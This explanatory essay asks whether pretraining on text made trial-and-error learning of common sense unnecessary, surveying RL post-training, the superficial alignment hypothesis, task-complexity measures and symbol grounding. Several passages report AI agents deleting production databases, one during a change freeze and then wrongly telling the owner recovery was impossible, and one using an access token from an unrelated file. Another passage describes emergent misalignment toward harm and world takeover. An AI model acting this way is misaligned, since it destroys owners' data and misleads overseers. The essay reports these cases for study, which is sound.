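# Whether Pretraining on Human Text Made Trial-and-Error Learning of Common Sense Unnecessary

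## Common sense, pretraining and learning by trial and error

In artificial intelligence research, common sense means the everyday knowledge of objects, people and likely consequences that adults share and seldom state, together with the ability to apply it. For most of the field's history, machines had very little of it, and researchers disagreed about how they would acquire it. Some expected to write the knowledge down for them, while others expected machines to learn as a child does, by trying things and learning from mistakes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem instead to have picked up a good deal of everyday knowledge from training on an enormous quantity of human writing. Researchers now disagree about whether this training made learning from mistakes unnecessary or only postponed the need for it.

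Physical common sense includes knowing that a glass knocked off a table falls and will probably break on a tiled floor. Social common sense includes knowing that a guest who spills wine on the host's carpet is expected to apologise and offer to help clean it up. Practical common sense includes knowledge so obvious that it looks odd in print, such as the fact that someone who left the car keys in the kitchen has to go there before going to the car, because nobody can pick up an object from across the house.

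The boundaries of common sense are unclear. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) sorts it into seven kinds, including numerical facts (people have ten fingers) and temporal ones (a trip abroad takes longer than a walk). *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024), a survey of definitions, includes one that separates common sense from encyclopedic knowledge, expert knowledge and whatever schools teach explicitly. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written at the US defence research agency DARPA, Gunning (2018) named three ingredients: an understanding of how physical things behave, an understanding of what people want and do, and the facts that an average adult knows. One reason machines lacked all three, he wrote, was that people rarely state the obvious because they don't need to. On the face of it, a machine trained on writing is therefore unlikely to acquire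 common sense.

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) describe common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience effectively in pursuit of ordinary goals. They treat a store of facts as only one part of that ability.

### Two early plans

Alan Turing (1950) thought that programming an adult mind directly would take too long, since about sixty people might need fifty years of steady work, even if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program, resembling a child's mind, and then educate it. Part of the education would use a punishment signal, which would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal, which would make it more likely to. Turing noted that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings. He had tried the method on one such child machine and, by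 his own account, had not really succeeded.

This is what trial-and-error learning still means. A system acts, something good or bad follows, and its later behaviour changes. But Turing did not expect punishments and rewards to be enough. If the teacher has no other way of communicating with the pupil, he argued, the pupil can receive roughly no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. So he wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, a language in which the teacher could give orders, and he expected it to greatly reduce the number of punishments. He was also not worried that the machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, because he took Helen Keller's education as proof that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow.

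In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, published a design for the "advice taker", a program that people would improve just by telling it things, without rewriting its code. They would state facts in formal logic, and the program would work out the immediate consequences. In McCarthy's example, a traveller needs to get to the airport. The program is given premises such as that the traveller is at a desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that one can walk around a home and drive around a county. It should conclude that the traveller should now walk to the car.

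In the discussion of McCarthy's paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected. He asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that matter to a given problem, and whether it might sometimes be cheaper to call a taxi. It was a good objection, and it is still relevant although the machines of that time are obsolete.

The best-known project on McCarthy's side was Cyc. Doug Lenat and his colleagues spent about 35 years writing down everyday facts for it by hand, such as that people who die stay dead, but they did not produce what Gunning called a generally useful commonsense service.

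In 2018, Gunning's paper still included both plans: one system would learn from experience, like a child, and another would learn by reading the Web, like a research librarian. Learning by reading succeeded first, though it hardly produced the searchable repository of facts he had in mind.

### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of mostly human text. Given the words "She dropped the glass on the kitchen tiles and it", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Before training, these probabilities are close to arbitrary. If the original text continues with "shattered", the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make "shattered" slightly more probable.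 It repeats this for an immense number of tokens, without anyone labeling sentences as true or false and without any physical trials.

Eventually "shattered" and "broke" get most of the probability and "sang" gets almost none. If the sentence mentions a thick carpet or a plastic cup, good prediction requires different probabilities. This is the main reason to suspect that such training captures something about glasses and floors as well as word order.

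Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to be helpful. When asked for the capital of France, it may reply by asking for the capital of Germany, since quiz questions tend to come in batches (Verma, 2026, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*).

Post-training is all training after pretraining that shapes behaviour. In one form, imitation, developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to give those responses a higher probability, token by token. This teaches form well, but Verma describes a weakness he saw when he trained a small model to use a search engine. He gave it thousands of expert examples, many of which showed people searching again after finding thin results. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma says it had learned what searching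 looks like, but not the judgement of when to search twice. This is one engineer's experience with one model, so it illustrates a limit of imitation but doesn't establish how large that limit is.

The other form is reinforcement learning (RL), the modern descendant of Turing's two signals. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Sometimes the scores come from people, who say which of two answers they prefer, though a second model trained to predict those preferences usually then does most of the scoring. In other cases a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Answers that merely sound good are less likely to pass these automatic checks, but a check can still measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training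 score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Everyday judgement is also hard to score automatically, because nobody has written a program to test, for example, whether a guest ought to apologise.

Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds to a base model. According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, it mostly selects a style and format for knowledge the model already gained in pretraining. Many experiments have studied whether RL can also create behaviour that the base model would practically never produce.

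### What a penalty changes

Negative feedback is a signal, from a person or from the result itself, that an action was wrong or unwanted. Suppose a model in RL training is asked how to clear up the broken glass. It gives 50% of its probability to picking up the pieces by hand, 40% to sweeping them up, 9% to vacuuming, and almost none to putting on thick gloves first. If it answers "by hand" and gets a penalty, the probability of that answer drops. Since the probabilities must still add up to 100%, the others rise, and sweeping gains the most because it was already the most likely alternative. Putting on gloves gains almost nothing, however good an idea it is, because it started near zero and the penalty carries no information about which alternative is right.

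Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analysed this redistribution token by token, then tested its effect by training a small mathematics model only on its wrong answers, with penalties and no rewards. The share of test problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.6% for the best standard method, which also uses rewards. They attribute the gain to penalties pushing the model towards tokens it already gave a substantial probability, which refines its existing knowledge and adds little that is new. They also found that each penalty has only a small effect on a token the model gives a probability close to 1. They consider this an advantage because it protects grammar and other basics, but presumably it also makes penalties slow to correct mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

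Penalties can also misfire. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, describe a "squeezing effect": when a penalty falls on an already rare answer and another answer dominates, the dominant answer absorbs most of the freed probability, whether or not it is any good. The two papers' results are mostly consistent, although they sound opposed. In both, probability moves towards answers the model already favours, which helps only if those answers are sensible. Both papers also used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, so applying either result to everyday judgement takes some extrapolation. Still, Turing's point about "Casabianca" holds up well. A bare "no" carries very little information, and a learner benefits from it to the extent that it already has decent alternatives.

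### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The question matters for safety because a system that has to learn from its mistakes must make them first. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) stated that the standard RL agents of the time, without prior knowledge, would avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something like it. They defined certain events in three Atari games as catastrophes, such as shooting one's own defences in *Space Invaders*, and let agents learn to play. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. That number is less worrying than it seems, since in *Pong*, for example, the ordinary game gives no reason to avoid the forbidden zone. The results for agents that received heavy penalties are more worrying. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes but never stopped altogether. In *Pong*, the researchers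 traced this to forgetting, as the agent had to repeat the catastrophe now and then to relearn that it was bad. The successful method used a person to block dangerous moves for the first four and a half hours, then a program that imitated that person's decisions. This brought catastrophes to zero in two games and cut them by a factor of 50 in *Road Runner*.

Outside games, some errors are final. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a badly chosen action may destroy an agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all of the mathematical theory of learning by trial assumes that later gains can make up for any early loss. A self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving carefully afterwards. In Liaw and Plaut's example, an agent knows only that one of two untried actions is limitlessly good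 and the other limitlessly bad, so it can only guess. Their solution gives the agent the option of doing nothing and lets it act only in situations close enough to familiar ones. They also prove that no method can guarantee good results if every situation is far from familiar.

An agent needs knowledge from outside its own trials to avoid disasters it has never caused. Pretraining is the obvious candidate, because human writing describes many disasters that others have experienced.

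The record of agents built on language models is not reassuring, though. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three incidents in which agents deleted production databases, the live ones that users depend on. In July 2025 a Replit agent deleted one during a declared freeze on changes, then wrongly told the owner that it could not be restored. In February 2026 a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command that destroyed the site's database and its automatic backups. Two months later an agent at PocketOS hit a login problem during a test task, found an overly powerful access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the database and its backups. All three owners recovered their data, but only from copies that the agents could not reach.

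Three anecdotes can't show how often this happens, but *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines long agent runs more systematically. Of the unsafe actions it identifies, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. The most common types were overwritten files (19), deletions of data (17) and destroyed databases (13), though these counts are modest.

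### Having knowledge, using it and acting on it

The models in these incidents were very likely trained on text saying that deleting a live database is bad, since engineers have written about this for decades. Perhaps that knowledge did not affect the models' decisions. Or perhaps it did, but the agent was wrong about its surroundings. The DataTalks.Club command, for example, relied on an out-of-date record of what was running.

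"Does the model have common sense?" therefore combines three questions that need separate answers. Does the model have the relevant knowledge? Does it use that knowledge without being prompted when the situation calls for it? Can it act well on that knowledge in the world, where objects slip, records become outdated and people do unexpected things?

Before chatbots became widespread, Brachman and Levesque distinguished between having commonsense knowledge and using it. They wrote that knowing whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear might win a trivia game, but people who ask for a little common sense want background knowledge to change what someone does next. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers for language models, applies much the same distinction to recent systems and attributes their errors to shortcuts that usually work rather than to missing knowledge of the world.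 Acting successfully is a further step, since a robot whose model contains the fact that wet glass is slippery may slow down because of it and still drop the glass.

These questions can have different answers, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Text might supply nearly all the knowledge, while trial and error remains the only reliable way to train a model to use it, or to get a gripper to close with the right force. The questions also require different evidence. A high score on a written quiz is strong evidence of a model's knowledge but very weak evidence of how it will act on a live database. Similarly, a robot dropping a glass does not show that its model lacked the knowledge that glass breaks.

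## The view that text supplies common sense and feedback only selects

Many researchers think that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge common sense requires, and that feedback has the smaller role of getting a model to use it. They argue that people have already tried many things and written down what happened. For example, many cooks have cracked a glass dish by moving it from a hot oven to a wet worktop, and some of them warned others. How-to guides and accident reports are full of such results. A reader can learn from them without breaking any dishes, much as people blind from birth learn a good deal about colour from what others say.

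In pretraining, though, a language model only learns to predict tokens, so the argument needs a reason why predicting warnings about glass dishes would teach a model about glass dishes. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave one in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," he said, referring to whatever led somebody to write that token. He agreed that the model learns statistics. But those statistics come from people with thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things, and he argued that a model can compress them only by capturing what in the world produces them.

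Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic illustrate the point with multiplication in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). A document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution is hard to continue correctly without some version of the multiplication algorithm, because there are too many such problems to memorise. They think accurate prediction also requires an understanding of "common-sense physics". For a social example, they use a story that the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed before any post-training. Linda asks David, an ex-colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and in the finished story David gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. A plausible version of this story requires some model of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

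Sutskever's claim depends heavily on the word "well". Pretraining rewards anything that makes the right token more probable, including shortcuts. A model might predict the cracked dish because "hot", "cold" and "crack" often occur close together, and if that shortcut rarely fails on ordinary text, training puts little pressure on the model to replace it. So the argument gives good reason to expect some knowledge of the world, but it doesn't establish how complete that knowledge is or how far it extends to unusual cases. Sutskever sounded less confident in a later interview with Patel in November 2025. He suggested that models may generalise inadequately, and that this, combined with RL training that developers design with tests in mind, could explain why models do better on tests than in real use.

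If a base model already has the knowledge, it has much less left to learn from feedback. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including those of real people, fictional characters and AI systems. A base model could answer a question about red wine on a carpet as a professional cleaner, a comedian or someone who is wrong. Post-training then refines one persona, the helpful Assistant, and makes it the default. Anthropic's plain-language summary describes this as promoting knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones.

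This would also explain how feedback that carries so little information can have such large effects. Building up a poem from rewards and punishments alone, as in Turing's example, is very slow. But picking one behaviour out of a million that the pupil already knows takes only about twenty yes-or-no answers, because 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million.

### Training effects that nobody put into the examples

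Some of the best evidence for selection comes from training that changes a model's behavior well beyond what the examples contain. Marks and colleagues discuss one such case, called "emergent misalignment". Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks, and afterwards it also expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. The code contained nothing about world domination, so that content presumably came from pretraining. Marks and colleagues explain the effect by treating each training example as evidence about a character. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on such code makes malicious characters more probable. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since doing what somebody asked is not a sign of malice.

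In another experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this. McCarthy wanted his advice taker to learn from statements in roughly this way, but the model did it without formal logic.

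Models' internal activity also provides some evidence for this view. Researchers have found a direction in it that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, assistant-like humans. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be lopsided, because if representations left over from pretraining are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will mostly find the old ones.

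These results are quite convincing about character, but they show less about competence. Selecting a careful character doesn't help if the model lacks the knowledge a careful person would use, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will struggle to write a reliable chemist. Marks and colleagues use nearly the same comparison to explain why assistants sometimes make strange mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Their model therefore relies on the assumption that pretraining supplied this knowledge and is not independent evidence for it.

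### The superficial alignment hypothesis and LIMA

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the selection view its best-known formulation, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. This led to a testable prediction that a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

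"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes training LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, to imitate good responses to 1,000 prompts, without any RL. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote another 200. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They judged its response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL from human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation even though the 1,000 examples included no multi-turn dialogues, and adding 30 of them greatly improved its conversations.

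For 2023, this was impressive behaviour from very little data, but the headline figure of 43% is weaker than it sounds because it combines wins with ties. A tie meant only that the worker found neither response significantly better. In the other 57% of cases, the workers preferred GPT-4. Critics also noticed that the paper reported no results from standard benchmarks, which was strange because they cost much less than human evaluation. The omission matters here because people's preference between two fluent responses shows little about whether either is correct.

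Another complaint was that developers use RL from human feedback largely to make harmful and false responses rare, which a comparison on ordinary prompts hardly measures. Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts, and it responded safely to 80% of them. But they wrote most of the test set themselves and reported no such safety figure for the other chatbots. One unsafe response in five would be a terrible rate for a product, and it counts against the claim that 1,000 examples are sufficient. It doesn't refute a hypothesis about where knowledge comes from, since a model could learn everything important in pretraining and still need a lot of training to behave consistently.

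### More examples, better scores

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran the missing benchmarks. They trained base models from the Llama and Mistral families by imitation on growing numbers of examples, from 100 to about 10,000, in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps. If a handful of examples were enough, scores would rise quickly and then level off. Instead, performance P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

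P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant the researchers fitted to the results. If b were 4, a model would need 16 times as many examples to double its score. Each equal gain in score takes more examples than the last, but the score keeps improving throughout the range they tested.

They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. The mathematics copy solved 46.5% of the test problems, and the LIMA copy solved 14.7%. When GPT-4o compared their responses using the judging instructions from the LIMA experiment, it chose the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. This strongly supports the complaint about preferences, at least for an AI judge and mathematics. On the multi-step factual questions, however, the judge favoured the more accurate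 copy.

The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by type. Errors of style and format mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is an oversimplification at best, but they allow that the models might have been learning to apply reasoning they already had, which is hard to distinguish from learning to reason better.

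One experiment tested a base model on 100 news events from after its pretraining. Each prompt stated an event and asked a question one step beyond it. For example, a prompt would state that Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023 and ask who the father of the artist with that song is. The base model answered 34% of the questions correctly, and a copy trained on older multi-step questions answered 71% correctly. Both had the same facts in their prompts, so the extra training improved the use of knowledge without supplying the news. The copy was trained by imitation, so the result doesn't show that trial and error is necessary, but it does show that getting a model to use the knowledge it has can take substantial work.

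Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training for open models, rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis but defends a version of the selection view. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. A team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. His own team raised the average score of a small model, OLMoE, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining alone. On this view, post-training can improve a model so much that "superficial" is the wrong word, even though all of the improvement draws on potential the base model already had.

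Lambert's main evidence is that RL training on a few thousand problems improves a model's mathematics more than training on millions of worked examples did. He takes this speed as a sign that RL reinforces behaviours the base model already has. That seems plausible, but one would also expect a good teaching method to work quickly. Experiments that give base models many attempts at each problem test the claim more directly.

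Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is a change of wording. A language model's last layer turns its internal state into a score for every possible next token. The researchers trained only an adjustment to this layer in the base version of Llama 2, so that it would imitate the outputs of the chat version. The adjustment can change which words the model picks, but not how it processes the text before them.

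This was enough to reproduce all of the chat version's improvement on tests of toxic and dangerous responses. It reproduced an average of 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and 58% on GSM8K. In the same experiments, training the 7-billion-parameter model on LIMA's examples worsened its harm score on dangerous requests from 3.84 to 4.63, while the chat version scored 1.00.

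In one example, a customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen small cheesecakes at $55. The base model added up the three prices and answered $203, as if she had bought a dozen of each. With the adjusted layer, the model began with "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price by the right number of dozens, but added the results incorrectly, to $894. The chat version got the correct total, $694. Multiplying prices by quantities is about as close to practical common sense as a mathematics test gets. Changing the choice of words seems to have been enough to bring it out here, but not to get the addition right.

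### Measuring adaptation in bits

By this point, some supporters of the hypothesis emphasised how few examples a model needs, some how few parameters have to change, and others that a good prompt can be enough without any training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured all three on one scale, the length of a computer program.

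The idea resembles leaving instructions for a cook. One line is enough to ask an experienced cook for onion soup for six, but somebody who has never seen a kitchen would need a longer note explaining onions, knives and heat. The difference in length reflects how much the experienced cook already knows.

In the formal version, a task T consists of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring answers. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

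C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same target when it can also use a model's weights θ, the parameters that training has set. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

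No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured their lengths. Each was a Python script plus a prompt, some training examples or a set of altered parameters. They used the model to compress the prompts and examples, so text the model could predict well took up little space. The shortest possible program could be shorter than any they built.

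The programs were short. The three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K math problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Going by the paper's figures for script sizes, most of those bytes were ordinary code for running the model, and fewer than 200 were about mathematics. With a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image file, the same model reached 78.4%. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations. For comparison, the pretraining data of Olmo3 7B came to about 24 terabytes.

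Longer programs did not improve the mathematics score much. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to argue, in reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, that a very high score may take far more information than a good one. Their own definition includes a target score for this reason. They also reply to Chen and colleagues that changing only the output layer produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, so the failure of that method doesn't show that mathematics needs deep changes. Both replies seem right, although the first makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Nobody has a principled way to decide how short a program must be, or how high it must score, to count as superficial, and the researchers decline to pick a threshold.

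Their results also suggest a more specific role for post-training. Pretraining raised the best mathematics score they could get with Olmo3 7B from 1.1% to 67.6%, but reaching that score took a program of about 5 million bits. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, the best score took about 6.2 gigabytes, nearly a whole new set of weights. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved scores little. In their interpretation, pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

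Both models' post-training included data for these same tasks, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the effect. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, an increase that pure selection doesn't obviously predict, though a better program for the base model may exist that nobody found.

### The cost of finding a short program

A short program can be very hard to find. A ten-digit safe combination takes about 33 bits to write down, but a burglar may have to try up to ten billion combinations. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the finished program, not the procedure that produced it. That is reasonable for working out how much information adaptation adds, but the procedure matters most when asking whether trial and error has become unnecessary.

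A program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible continuation would be quite short, so perfect chess counts as a simple task under this definition, even without a pretrained model. But no real computer could finish the calculation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly criticises Kolmogorov complexity, the older measure that task complexity generalises, for assuming observers with unlimited computing power. The paper proposes an alternative based on what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

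The smallest adaptation came from trial and error. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a version of Qwen2.5 with 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. This worked only with RL, and training by imitation needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The result supports both sides. Twenty-six bytes are far too few to teach arithmetic, so the model must have had nearly all of the ability already, but finding those bytes took many scored attempts.

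Trial and error also entered the measurements of Vergara-Browne and colleagues in a less visible way. To get good example responses for the instruction-following task, they used a model that had gone through RL on the same kind of instructions. The model wrote ten responses to each prompt, and they kept the correct ones. Part of the search was therefore done before they measured any lengths.

The best reply is that after pretraining, the search itself takes much less computation. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this with a very crude search. They added random noise to the weights of up to 5,000 copies of a model, scored each copy on a small training set, and combined the answers of the best 50 by vote. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, this matched or beat standard RL methods in most of their comparisons. The comparison slightly favors random guessing, since the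 RL-trained models usually answered only once, and voting improved them too.

Without pretraining, the same method achieved almost nothing at any model size, and it didn't help a very small pretrained model either. Gan and Isola compare good solutions to a needle in a haystack without pretraining and to a thicket with it, because they are densely packed around the pretrained weights. Guessing and checking is still trial and error, but it takes only a few thousand guesses after pretraining and would never finish from scratch.

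Some of the gains from the guesses were trivial. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0% of the questions became correct only because the answer now appeared in the required format. On another 12.3%, the answer itself had been wrong and was now right. The gains also levelled off with more guesses and larger models, and Gan and Isola leave open how far this kind of search can go beyond the base model's abilities.

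### Tasks that people have already written about

Nearly all of these experiments used mathematics, coding, translation or instruction following. The selection view is most likely to hold for these tasks, because people have published enormous numbers of worked sums and translated sentences, and a program can score the answers. Task complexity can't be defined without a scoring rule, which everyday judgement mostly lacks. Quizzes about physical common sense have answer keys, but a short program that raised a quiz score would show only that the model can easily be made to answer questions about objects.

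Program length could be misleading for physical skills. The force with which a particular gripper should hold a particular wet glass is a single number that fits in a couple of bytes. By the measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, a model that lacks only this number is almost fully adapted. But if nobody has published the number, someone has to find it by trying different forces on the glass. A robot that handles thousands of different objects needs either thousands of such numbers or a rule for estimating them, and results on school mathematics are poor evidence about whether pretraining supplies that rule.

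## The view that common sense needs a body, goals and consequences

Some researchers doubt that any amount of text could supply common sense. One objection is that a language model's words have no connection to the things they name. Another is that people never put much of their everyday skill into words, so nobody can learn it by reading. A third is that a system trained to predict text has no goals and is unaffected by the results of what it does. Critics often make these objections together, but each objection implies a different kind of failure. For example, a camera might help connect words with things, but it would not teach a robot how hard to squeeze a wet glass.

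### Words defined only by other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each unfamiliar character is defined by other unfamiliar characters, so the search never reaches what any of them means. Harnad thought someone who already spoke another language could learn this way with difficulty, much as people decipher ancient scripts, but that someone with no first language would find it impossible. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols can get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

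Harnad's answer was that the most basic words must name categories that a learner can pick out with the senses. A child sees many horses and learns which features separate them from mules and donkeys. After learning "horse" and "stripes" this way, the child can learn "zebra" from a description and recognise one on first sight. So Harnad thought words could teach a great deal, provided that some of them were connected to the world. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, he aimed the argument at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He considered neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models, a natural candidate for learning the sensory categories. But he meant networks that receive sensory input, and a model trained only on text receives none.

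In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models. They defined meaning as the relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that a system that receives only form cannot learn that relation.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult, it avoids detection by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks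 A, who has a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what to suggest. When Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

As a forecast of what models would write, this has proved wrong, since any current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus overheard only two people, while a language model has read text by an enormous number. Bender and Koller argued that quantity makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. That is true of a learner that only memorises, but one that works out how words relate to one another can answer questions it has never seen.

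Bender and Koller's point about coconuts is stronger. The octopus can't learn from intercepted messages alone which of the objects in front of it is a coconut. But the argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that captioned photographs, or data in which people have labelled how sentences relate, could teach some meaning. Many current chatbots learn from images and human ratings as well as text, so the argument applies to them only in part.

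### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. Reference is the connection between a word and the object it picks out. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" even though neither term picks out an object.

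Even for "postage stamp", they argue, the physical object doesn't determine the meaning. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass or build them larger than a house, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to get it delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, here payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call these relations the concept's conceptual role. When credit cards arrived, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps, although the stamps themselves hadn't changed.

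Piantadosi and Hill think text contains good clues to these relations because people's concepts produced it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity causes. They also mention a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional system from measurements along just one dimension. They use it only to warn that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can infer from text.

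They concede, though, that the octopus lacks some parts of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, and that experience of acting and perceiving may lead to the most human-like understanding. For common sense, this concession matters more than whether what the octopus has counts as "meaning". Most of what a waiter needs to know about a glass is its weight and how it feels when it starts to slip, even though these may be a small part of the concept.

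Another reply is that models could inherit reference from people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this argument to Mandelkern and Linzen. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. A model trained on that community's writing may refer to the galaxy in much the same way. This might well be right about reference, but it helps little with common sense, since a person can refer to a carburettor without knowing how to fit one. About half of the language-processing researchers who responded to a 2022 survey, cited in the same work, agreed with the more general claim that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

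### What the statistics of text give away

William Merrill and several groups of colleagues studied part of this dispute mathematically. They asked whether a perfect predictor of text could identify, from probabilities alone, when one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, began with an artificially simple speaker, who picks at random from all the sentences that are true in the situation the speaker believes in. If n(w) sentences are true in situation w, the speaker says each of them with probability 1/n(w). The probability of sentence x appearing twice in a row, p(xx), is therefore the sum of p(w)/n(w)² over all situations in which x is true. The probability of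 x followed by y, p(xy), is a sum of the same terms, but only over situations in which both x and y are true. The two sums are equal exactly when there is no situation in which x is true and y is false. In other words:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

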